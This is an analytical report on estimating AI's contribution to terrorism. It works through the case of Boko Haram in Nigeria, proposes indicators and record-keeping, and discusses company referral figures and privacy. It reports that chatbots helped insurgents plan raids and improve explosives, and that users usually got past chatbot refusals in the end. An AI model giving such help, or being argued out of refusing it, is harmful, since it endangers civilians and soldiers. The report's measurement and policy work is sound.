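Assessors can turn such evidence into a probability. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent chance that AI was necessary, which is odds of 1 to 9. The attacker had failed to find the information elsewhere, which the assessor judges four times as likely if AI was necessary as if it was not. The odds become 4 to 9. The attacker also had a simpler plan, which she judges half as likely if AI was necessary. The odds fall to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18 percent. These factors are judgments, but other assessors can see and challenge them. Two pieces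 of evidence from the same chat should not count twice.

Several assessors should read the same file and write down their probabilities before discussing them. If five of them give 5, 10, 10, 20 and 55 percent, the median is 10 percent, but the person who said 55 may have noticed something important. They should then exchange reasons, revise their estimates if they wish, and publish both rounds. They should also give separate probabilities that, without AI, the attack would have happened later and that it would have killed fewer people. Where possible, the file should omit whether the attack succeeded, because any advice can look decisive in hindsight.

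Nobody can check these probabilities against what would have happened without AI, but adding them up allows a comparison with other methods. Suppose assessors examine 12 attacks by AI users and give eight of them a 5 percent probability, three of them 20 percent and one of them 60 percent. The expected number of attacks that AI made possible is

8 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.6

That is about 13 percent of the 12. If AI prevented no attacks by its users, and the 12 are typical, r is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.13), or about 1.15, compared with 2.25 in the invented case-control study. Chance or confounding could explain a gap of that size, as could influences that assessors missed, such as months of encouragement in chats that investigators never recovered.

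## A worked case: AI and the rise in attacks in north-east Nigeria

Much of the evidence about an insurgent army's use of AI has to come from former members, because police rarely recover its chat logs. The best-documented case is Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, where terrorist attacks rose sharply in 2025. Former members say the group was using AI before attacks rose, but their accounts cannot show whether AI caused the increase.

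Conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The name Boko Haram covers two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to Islamic State's international network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) does not. *Boko Haram* (2024), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), dates the split to 2016 and notes that they operate in significantly different ways.

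### What former members told Juelich

On July 10, 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Few former members will discuss such matters with an outsider, and Juelich told France 24 (2026), in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, that she still needed to build a lot of trust after almost a decade of work on the case.

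Her interviewees described chatbots as general problem-solvers. They said the group had asked for help with planning raids, maintaining weapons, identifying captured equipment, improving explosive devices and reviewing past attacks. The chatbots refused some requests, but trained users said they could usually get an answer in the end.

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025 and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Former JAS members said they had learned from different jihadist contacts. Both factions set up dedicated AI teams. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people, although a former JAS commander described a team of 23, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent their questions to a commander or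 an AI team and received answers back.

Some of the claimed gains are specific enough to test. One former fighter said that his group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Another former member credited AI with more powerful explosions, but said the bomb-makers had also been studying the problem themselves. The AI teams also included engineers and weapons specialists. These accounts fit code 2 (specific help) on the five-point scale for AI's contribution. Code 3 would require evidence that the specialists lacked a skill and that a chatbot supplied it.

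The advice could also be dangerous to the fighters themselves. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while training for a technique that AI had suggested. Yet one former fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

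Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible, according to HSToday. Her interviewees are not a random sample of fighters, because they all survived, left the group and agreed to talk. Specialists were also more likely than ordinary fighters to have seen the laptops. The proportion of interviewees who mention AI therefore can't be used to estimate how many units had it.

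Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews fit what his own work had begun to uncover. That makes it more credible that the group used AI, but doesn't help estimate the effect.

### Which years the interviews cover

Press accounts disagree about when Juelich held the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 dates the last ones to mid-2025. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, places them in the year before publication, and the Washington Examiner places them in 2025 and 2026. Some of these accounts may have confused the dates of the interviews with those of the events interviewees described.

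The sources agree more closely on when the events took place, which matters more here. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report based on an interview with Juelich, states that the study covers AI use from 2023 through 2024 and that only one former militant could speak about 2025. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved in 2024. Almost all of the testimony therefore concerns the period before the rise.

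### How many attacks there were

The Global Terrorism Index recorded 20 Islamic State attacks in Nigeria in 2024 and 92 in 2025. Deaths from terrorism by all groups in Nigeria rose by 46 percent to 750, which implies about 514 in 2024. The deaths include those caused by other groups, so dividing 750 by 92 would not give the number of deaths per Islamic State attack.

Other counts are much higher. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025), a report by Malik Samuel on ISWAP's resurgence, counted more than 300 incidents in 2025 by June, including at least 16 military bases overrun. ISS Today's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports more than 200 ISWAP attacks and at least 500 deaths since early 2025.

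Samuel's count is higher partly because it covers the Lake Chad Basin, which extends into Niger, Chad and Cameroon. The different time periods make the gap harder to explain, since he reached 300 in half a year and the Index recorded 92 in a full year. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what was counted and how the information was gathered. The term "incident" can cover more than terrorist attacks. Samuel also drew on interviews with former fighters, community leaders and security officials, while the Index relies on open sources.

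Only the Index figures can be used to compare 2025 with 2024, because they cover both years with one method. The ratio of the 2025 figure to the 2024 figure is 92 ÷ 20, or 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 7.5 if attacks vary only by chance. If the underlying rate also varies by 30 percent from year to year, the interval widens to 1.8–12, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

A change in attribution could still produce much of the increase. Suppose Nigeria had 100 attacks in each year, of which 20 were attributed to Islamic State in 2024 and 92 in 2025. The recorded total would rise just as much with no additional violence. The rise in deaths suggests that violence did get worse, because the death count doesn't depend on which group is held responsible. An analyst should still recount the attacks in both years, including unattributed ones.

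### Whether the timing and size fit AI

AI training reportedly began in 2023, and Chow describes AI use throughout 2024, but the Index shows the jump only in 2025. This delay is compatible with AI as a cause, since fighters may have needed a year or two to learn to use the tools well, and training continued into 2025. But the interviewees said AI had made raids more efficient and explosions more powerful by the time they left. If those gains were large enough to multiply attacks, some increase should have appeared before 2025.

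The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. In the formula R = 1 + p(r − 1), p is now the share of attacks that units with AI would have carried out without it. If all units had AI, it could account for the whole increase only by making them 4.6 times as active. If half had it, it would have to make those units 8.2 times as active. None of the gains that former members described comes close to showing an effect that large.

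One of their claims could, however, explain a large rise in the number of attacks. If a force of 2,000 sends each man on one raid, it can carry out ten raids with 200 men each or 100 raids with 20. Advice to send fewer men on each raid could therefore multiply attacks without adding fighters, though total deaths might grow much less. If this explains the rise, raids should have become smaller in units that received the advice, which researchers can check.

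### Rival explanations

Foreign support is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI, because the same people brought both. The trainers supplied laptops and encryption tools, and Juelich thinks knowledge of AI spreads between jihadist groups through the routes they have long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If a unit improved after a visit, the cause could be anything the visitors taught.

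Drones may also explain the rise. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* dates ISWAP's first direct attack with armed drones to April 2025, which fits the timing of the rise better than the first AI training does. Some former members, though, said they had used AI to improve drones. Drones are a rival cause if a unit would have had them anyway. But if it would have had no working drones without AI, its drone attacks are part of AI's effect, and adjusting for drone use would remove that part from the estimate.

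Army withdrawals from small posts could also increase attacks, since they would leave nearby villages and roads easier to raid, whatever tools the attackers had. The order of events matters here too, because the army may leave an area after raids there have increased.

Rivalry between the factions could raise or lower the number of recorded attacks. bicc's *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025) attributes Boko Haram's earlier decline partly to fighting between ISWAP and JAS after the death of the JAS leader Abubakar Shekau. A lull in that fighting would free men for attacks on the army and civilians. More fighting between the factions could also raise the number, because the Index includes clashes between militant groups.

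ISS Today attributes the resurgence largely to informant networks that include fighters' relatives and friends. This explanation requires no new technology. ISS Today also describes JAS as bolder, so an explanation that applies only to ISWAP may be incomplete.

### Why the Sahel is a poor comparison

Attacks and deaths fell in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, from the institute that publishes the Index. It is tempting to use countries where violence fell as a stand-in for Nigeria without AI. In Burkina Faso, terrorism deaths fell to 55.2 percent of the previous year's total. Difference-in-differences would then give

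1.46 ÷ 0.552 ≈ 2.6

as if something had multiplied Nigerian deaths by 2.6. But much of Burkina Faso's fall came from a drop in killings of civilians, at a time when jihadists in the region were trying to win local support. There is no reason to think that deaths in Nigeria would otherwise have fallen in the same way.

Groups in the Sahel may also have been using AI. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate active in Mali and Burkina Faso, has used it to modify drones. Juelich considers it likely that Islamic State has given its other affiliates similar training. The declines elsewhere are therefore some evidence against the idea that AI greatly increases attacks wherever insurgents use it, but they do not show what Nigeria's total would have been without AI.

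### Comparing units by date of adoption

A better study would compare units within Boko Haram that began using AI at different times. These units fight the same army in the same war, so researchers would be less likely to mistake a nationwide change for an effect of AI. ISS Today describes field commanders with about 400 fighters each, and each commander's force could count as one unit. UNIDIR maps both factions' components, leaders and areas of operation.

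Researchers would first have to establish when each unit first used AI advice in an operation. Former members could place this before or after attacks with known dates. At least two people should date each unit's first use independently, and researchers should check their answers against seized laptops or subscription payments where they can. Researchers should settle the dates before looking at the attack figures, because otherwise they could easily conclude that a unit started using AI just when it became more successful.

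The next step is to compare the change in units that adopted AI with the change in units that had not yet done so. The numbers here are invented:

| | Raids in the year before | Raids in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted AI | 30 | 75 |
| Units that had not yet adopted it | 20 | 40 |

Raids by the adopters increased 2.5-fold, while raids by the other units doubled. The estimated effect of AI is the ratio of these increases, 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 2.5. The true uncertainty is greater because one commander's raids are not independent of each other. If there were only six units and three had adopted AI, there would be 20 ways to choose the three adopters, so even the most extreme result would have a 5 percent probability if AI had no effect.

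Units that adopted AI earlier should not serve as the comparison group, because its effect on them may still be growing. Suppose AI raises an early adopter's raids from 10 to 12 and then to 15, while a second unit adopts AI in the last year and its raids rise from 10 to 12 as a result. Dividing the second unit's growth in that year by the early adopter's gives 1.2 ÷ 1.25, or 0.96. AI would appear to have reduced the second unit's raids by 4%, when it actually increased them by 20%.

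Leaders gave access only to trusted people, and if they favored their best commanders, the adopters might have improved faster even without AI. Researchers should therefore check whether adopters were already improving faster than other commanders before they had AI. A commander without a laptop may still send questions to an AI team, so researchers should also record indirect access. Otherwise they will treat some exposed units as unexposed and underestimate the effect.

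Comparing all of ISWAP with all of JAS would reveal less, because both factions adopted AI and they fight differently. JAS can still help test whether foreign support explains ISWAP's gains. If JAS units improved after adopting AI, despite receiving little other foreign help, that explanation would be weaker.

The Index contains too few attacks for such a study. If adopters and other units had each carried out 10 of the 20 attacks in 2024, and the total had risen to 92 the next year, AI would have had to make the adopters' attacks grow roughly four times as much as the others' for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A broader conflict database such as ACLED would be more suitable, and researchers would need data from before 2023, when training began.

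### Scoring raids and interviewing the other units

Coders would score each raid for coordination and technical difficulty without knowing which unit carried it out or whether that unit had AI. They would also record how many attackers took part and how many died, because lethality excludes attackers' deaths and would miss the reduction in losses that former members described. The outcome for explosive devices would be the share that functioned. The army has reason to understate its losses and ISWAP to exaggerate them, so coders should look for independent evidence, such as hospital records.

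Researchers should also interview former members of units that never adopted AI, and begin by asking everyone what changed in how their unit fought. Asking about chatbots first would encourage people to credit chatbots for the change. If 12 of 20 people from units with AI and 11 of 20 from units without it described smaller, better-coordinated raids, the change would probably have another cause, unless the AI's advice had also reached the units without it.

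The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Results that would favor it |
|---|---|
| AI advice | Raids become smaller or more effective soon after each unit adopts AI, mainly in tasks for which it sought advice |
| Other foreign support | Units improve after foreign trainers visit, including units that received no AI |
| Drones | The increase is mostly in drone attacks and starts when drones arrive, with or without AI |
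| Army withdrawals | Attacks rise near abandoned posts, equally for units with and without AI |
| Rivalry between factions | Attacks on the army and civilians rise when the factions stop fighting each other, or the increase consists mainly of their clashes |
| Better informants | Units with new informants improve, whether or not they have AI |
| Changed attribution | Islamic State attacks rise, but a recount that includes unattributed attacks does not |

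Several of these explanations could be partly right. If every ISWAP unit that got a laptop also got other help from the same visitors, researchers may be able to estimate only the combined effect of AI and foreign support, unless they find units that received one without the other.

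## What to record now, and who holds the data

The proposed comparison of Boko Haram's units would depend on former fighters' memories of when their units started using AI, because nobody recorded it at the time. Elsewhere, police, prosecutors and AI companies can still record such facts as cases arise, before the evidence is lost.

### Seven indicators, in order of value

The ranking favors indicators that bear directly on AI's effect and depend little on how hard anyone looks for them.

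| Rank | Indicator | Definition | Holder | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI use in plots | Share of completed, failed and foiled plots with AI use, each recorded as yes, no or not examined | Police and prosecutors | Every six months |
| 2 | Missing skills | Plots whose method required a skill that nobody involved had beforehand | Police, with independent coders | Yearly |
| 3 | Working devices | Devices that functioned, divided by all devices that attackers tried to set off | Bomb-disposal units and forensic laboratories | Yearly |
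| 4 | Planning time | Median days from first planning to attempt | Police and prosecutors | Yearly |
| 5 | Company action | Accounts closed and people referred to police for violent extremism, per million users | AI companies | Quarterly |
| 6 | Suspicious purchases | Sellers' reports of suspicious attempts to buy controlled materials | National police contact points | Monthly |
| 7 | Extremist guidance | New guides to using AI, not counting reposts | Police internet units and research groups | Monthly |

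Every one of these can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI's effect on attacks.

| Indicator | What a rise would suggest | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in plots | More plotters rely on AI | Wider use by everybody, or more device searches |
| Missing skills | Chatbots are replacing training or accomplices | Online videos, human mentors, or gaps in what police know about the plotter |
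| Working devices | Attackers are more competent | Simpler devices, or failures that nobody reports |
| Planning time | Plots meet more obstacles (a fall would fit faster preparation with AI) | Older plotters, harder methods, or better evidence of early planning |
| Company action | More users have violent plans | More users, better detection, or looser referral rules |
| Suspicious purchases | More people are trying to build devices | New duties on sellers, or better-trained staff |
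| Extremist guidance | Groups are more interested in AI | Closer monitoring, or one prolific author |

The most important fact to record is whether the plotter used AI, because without it the rest of the case file reveals little about AI. The entry should be "yes" if the plotter used AI to prepare the plot, "no" if investigators searched the plotter's devices and accounts and found no such use, and "not examined" in every other case. Hall (2025) warns in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual review of British terrorism law, that examining devices is taking longer and longer because they now store so much data. Without the third option, police would probably enter "no" for a phone they had not had time to search.

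Chat logs can make an attacker's planning time look longer by revealing earlier steps. Suppose a man starts planning in January, buys materials in May and attacks in June. If the purchase is the first trace he leaves, his planning seems to have taken one month. If he also asked a chatbot about targets in January, police will record five months. Chat logs could therefore hide a real drop in planning time, so the file should include the dates of both the first trace of any kind and the first purchase or scouting trip.

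Foiled plots add another problem because an arrest cuts the planning short. Analysts can treat the planning time before the arrest as a minimum, as medical researchers do with survival times for patients who are still alive when a study ends. That method assumes police are as likely to catch fast plotters as slow ones, but police have more time to catch the slow ones.

Changes in the law can hide any effect of AI on the number of sellers' reports. Hall lists new duties on British sellers of poisons and explosive precursors among the legislative changes of 2023. Any later increase in their reports would have coincided with the spread of chatbots.

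Guidance ranks last because it is far removed from an attack. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, the defense analyst Ryan Brobst writes that Islamic State has circulated a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" and trains supporters in person. The guide is evidence that the group wants its supporters to use AI, but not that they follow the advice or succeed because of it.

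### Why foiled plots can rise before deaths do

The lower-ranked indicators tend to change earlier. Someone might read a guide in January, consult a chatbot in February, buy materials in April and attack in June, and police might arrest him at any point. There are also more plots than attacks, so random variation is less likely to obscure a change in the rate of plots.

The invented country has 100 plots, ten attacks and 20 deaths a year. If these numbers vary only by chance and police learn of half the plots, a comparison of two years would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 65 percent rise in plots. Attacks would have to rise by 180 percent to be as easy to detect. A rise in deaths would be even harder to detect, because one attack can account for much of a year's total.

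But earlier indicators also depend more on the work of police and companies. The number of foiled plots rises when police improve, and it can fall while the danger grows. Suppose police usually stop 30 plots a year, but AI shortens preparation so much that they stop only 20 and the other ten become attacks. Analysts should therefore always read foiled plots alongside attacks. A jump in purchases or account closures is a good reason to examine recent cases closely, but it is not a measure of terrorism.

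### Correcting a company's count

OpenAI's more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, set against its 1.2 billion weekly users, come to about

200 ÷ 1,200 = 0.17 referrals per million weekly users

or one for every six million. The next table invents a figure for a year earlier, along with the share of dangerous users whom the company detects and refers.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
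|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 100 (invented) | 200 | +100% |
| Weekly users | 800 million | 1,200 million | +50% |
| Referrals per million users | 0.125 | 0.167 | +33% |
| Share of dangerous users referred (invented) | 30% | 40% | +33% |
| Dangerous users per million | 0.42 | 0.42 | None |

Referrals doubled because the number of users grew and detection improved. The share of users who were dangerous did not rise.

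A company can correct for changes in its number of users with a count it already has. Correcting for changes in detection is harder. The company could run the same set of test conversations through the system every quarter, without telling reviewers which accounts are tests, and record how many the reviewers would refer. It could also note whether each referral would have met the previous year's rules.

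OpenAI has already changed its rules for referring accounts to the police once. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without alerting the police. Reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today, because its criteria now allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. The change in rules would therefore add one referral to the count for the same conversations.

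The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. A count of accounts can therefore exceed the number of people using them. OpenAI similarly warns that several of its reports of child sexual abuse material may concern the same user.

World events can raise account closures too. Hall describes a "massive uptick" in offenses of supporting Hamas in Britain after October 7, 2023, but no significant increase in the threat of attacks. If people had typed similar statements of support into a chatbot, closures for violent extremism could have jumped without any new plots. Companies should keep separate counts of users who seem to be planning violence and users who praise it.

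### What companies publish today

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), after software flags a conversation, reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which may end in a referral. The post contains no counts for any of these stages.

OpenAI's October announcement gave a total of 200 referrals, but Rijo points out that it does not break them down by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, which he denies. The other concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither appears to be terrorism, so the referrals may include very few terrorist plots.

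Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI also did not say how many accounts it had banned or paused, or how many chats had been ended. Those numbers are about to become harder to interpret. OpenAI said ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause accounts after several such chats. If chats end earlier, reviewers may have less to assess, and referrals could fall even if users are just as dangerous.

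OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but OpenAI has not committed to including referral counts. For research on terrorism, the most useful contents would be:

- the number of people, as well as accounts, at each stage from flag to referral
- separate totals for political violence and private grudges
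- users and referrals by country
- the date of every change in the rules
- what happened to the people referred, as far as police will disclose it

OpenAI's figures on government requests are more detailed, but they cover all crimes. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, requests for account data other than content rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. The number of requests is also a poor guide to how often police receive data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but for only one of the ten emergency requests.

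AI laboratories also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, explains how romance scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations. These descriptions help investigators recognize a method, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of misuse because the company chooses the cases and doesn't state how many it left out.

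Figures from different AI companies would be hard to combine because the companies have no shared category for terrorism and violent extremism. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) compared the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats it as a distinct risk.

### What governments require today

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Misuse counts only if it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is a listed cause, but advice on an ordinary bomb or a vehicle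 attack is not. The law would not have required a report on the Las Vegas or Palm Springs bombings. The office's first anonymized summary is due in 2027 and will probably contain little about terrorism.

The EU's AI Act has a broader test. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including any in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death. A fatal attack planned with a chatbot might qualify. However, the company would have to judge whether its chatbot contributed, often without seeing the police file. A foiled plot in which nobody was hurt would usually not count. Heath notes that the AI Office can impose significant fines, but that the code of practice for these companies does not list terrorism as a separate risk.

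OpenAI also reports publicly under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and its *Transparency Report 2025* covers that calendar year. The law's reporting rules concern online content moderation, so they are not designed to show how many users planned attacks.

Europol does not break down its published totals by AI use. Adding a field for this would be the simplest improvement available in Europe, since member states already report their cases every year. However, they would have to agree on what "not examined" means and when preparations become a plot.

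In the United States, Representative Pfluger's bill, which the House passed in November 2025, would require assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI, not case counts. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), was introduced on June 11. It also assigns the assessments to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whereas Heath describes a version led by the Director of National Intelligence. According to Modern Action's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, the Senate bill was still in committee, and its requirement would end after five years unless Congress extended it. The bill will die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass the same text first.

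*Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (Office of Sen. Rick Scott, 2026) says the assessments would be public and congressional committees would be briefed within 30 days. But Scott describes them as assessments of designated terrorist organizations. Lone attackers carry out most fatal attacks in the West, so a report limited to those organizations could miss most of the relevant cases. According to Heath, the bill also places no duties on AI developers.

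Canada responded to Tumbler Ridge with Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill includes crisis intervention protocols for chatbots in cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. Academics and lawyers quoted in البلاد's *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار مميت في مدرسة* (2026) warn that loopholes and a long implementation period could undermine it. The protocols alone would not produce comparable statistics.

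### A minimum record for every plot

Police and prosecutors could fill most of these gaps by keeping a short, standard record of every completed, failed or foiled plot, whether or not they suspect that AI played a part.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Case | A code instead of a name, the country, the number of plotters and their age groups |
| Outcome | Completed, failed or foiled |
| Classification | Terrorism, other targeted violence or undecided, with the date of each decision |
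| Discovery | How police first learned of the plot, including any alert from an AI company |
| Dates | First trace of planning, first purchase or scouting trip, first use of AI, and attempt or arrest |
| AI use | Yes, no or not examined, and whether the model ran online or offline |
| Search | Which devices and company accounts investigators examined |
| Chat evidence | None, the plotter's messages only, or the chatbot's answers as well |
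| AI's contribution | A code or range on the five-point scale, with encouragement recorded separately |
| Skills | Relevant training of the plotter and any accomplices before the plot |
| Device | None, functioned, failed or seized before use |
| Changes | The date of every update, including the first public report of AI use |

The work would be modest because there are few terrorist attacks to record. The EU had 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, and Hall counts only two completed attacks in Great Britain in 2023.

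Chat evidence needs its own field because case files can leave out the AI's answers. In the Florida case that OpenAI referred to the FBI, federal agents gave local police two months of the man's chats, but the file contained only his own messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the material OpenAI supplied has the same gap. Without the answers, a coder can give only a range on the five-point scale, and a defendant may find it harder to show what he meant.

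The date an attack was classified matters because its motive can take years to establish. After the 2021 attack at Liverpool Women's Hospital, police investigated for two years before concluding that the attacker had most likely acted on a grievance about his asylum claim.

### Linking company logs to case files

Police know who plotted, while AI companies know what users typed. A study of AI's effect needs both, and Heath proposes a dedicated channel for intelligence on terrorists' use of AI. It would collect reports from platforms, AI laboratories and governments, validate them, and send the results back. War on the Rocks makes a related case for governments to share national-security intelligence with AI developers. Both proposals are mainly about stopping threats. Research requires a narrower link with stricter rules:

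1. For each plot, police use the ordinary legal process to ask a fixed list of companies whether the plotter had an account. They ask in every case, including those with no sign of AI use.
2. Police and companies convert names, phone numbers and email addresses into codes using a shared secret key.
3. An independent statistical office without the key compares the codes and finds the matches.
4. Approved researchers study the matched records in a secure facility, without names, and publish only totals.

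The link would also provide an estimate of the detection share, to replace the invented figure in the table above. Suppose 20 known plotters had discussed their plans with a company's chatbot, and the company had referred eight of them beforehand. Its share would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 19 to 64 percent. The calculation must include foiled plots, because a successful referral can stop a plotter from becoming an attacker. It would still leave out plotters whom nobody caught.

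Matching will miss people who use false details, a friend's account or an offline model. Publishing small numbers could also identify people. A table showing one attack in Malta by a teenager who used a chatbot would identify him even without a name. The statistical office would have to combine countries or years before publishing, which protects privacy but means a change would take longer to detect.

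### Privacy objections and the replies to them

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the debate about balancing privacy against public safety that started with OpenAI's decision not to alert the police before Tumbler Ridge. Critics of closer monitoring have a strong statistical argument that most flagged users would be harmless. Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, or 1,200 of 1.2 billion. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would flag 1,080 dangerous people and about 120,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The harmless group would include novelists, students and people describing violent thoughts because they want help.

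Human review removes many of these errors, but it lets strangers read private conversations, and the remaining errors can do serious harm. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. Fear of such consequences may also stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it might have persuaded to seek help.

Brobst wants laboratories to go further than current policy by working with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illicit activities, even when the conversations do not immediately violate the terms of use. That might reveal plots earlier, but it would also expose more lawful users to investigation.

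The common record covers people police are already investigating, and companies can publish totals from reviews they already carry out. Only linking company logs to case files to measure AI's effect would involve a new use of personal data. A legislature could limit that use to research, set a date for deleting the codes, and bar police from using the matches to open investigations.

Such limits may not last, because an agency looking for suspects would be tempted to use a research database. An independent reviewer with access to secret files could check whether the limits are being followed, but would need to be able to report misuse publicly. Britain already has such a reviewer, Hall, who describes broadly comparable roles in Australia and Ireland, although neither has quite the same freedom.

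Requiring police to record "yes" or "no" in every case could do harm. Hall asks whether the time needed to examine devices can justify ever-increasing use of detention powers at ports and borders. A requirement to search every device for AI use would add to the pressure to use those powers. "Not examined" must therefore remain an acceptable answer, even though it leaves researchers with less complete data.

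Using a particular tool could also come to count as evidence of guilt. Hall cites Turkey, which treated anyone who used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as a member of a banned terrorist organization. Many people run AI models offline for privacy or work, so the case record should note an offline model only when investigators find that someone used it in preparing a plot.

Plotters who fear being referred to police may switch to offline AI models. Suppose 60 of 100 plotters use online chatbots and ten use offline models. After news reports about referrals, the numbers change to 40 and 30. If companies detect the same share of plotters on their chatbots as before, they will refer a third fewer plotters to police, although 70 still use AI.

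Publishing totals should add little to the risk that users switch to offline models, because OpenAI already announces that it reports users to the police. Publishing the exact signs that trigger a review would add much more, so companies should show those only to an independent auditor. Investigators can measure some of the switch by looking for offline models on seized computers.
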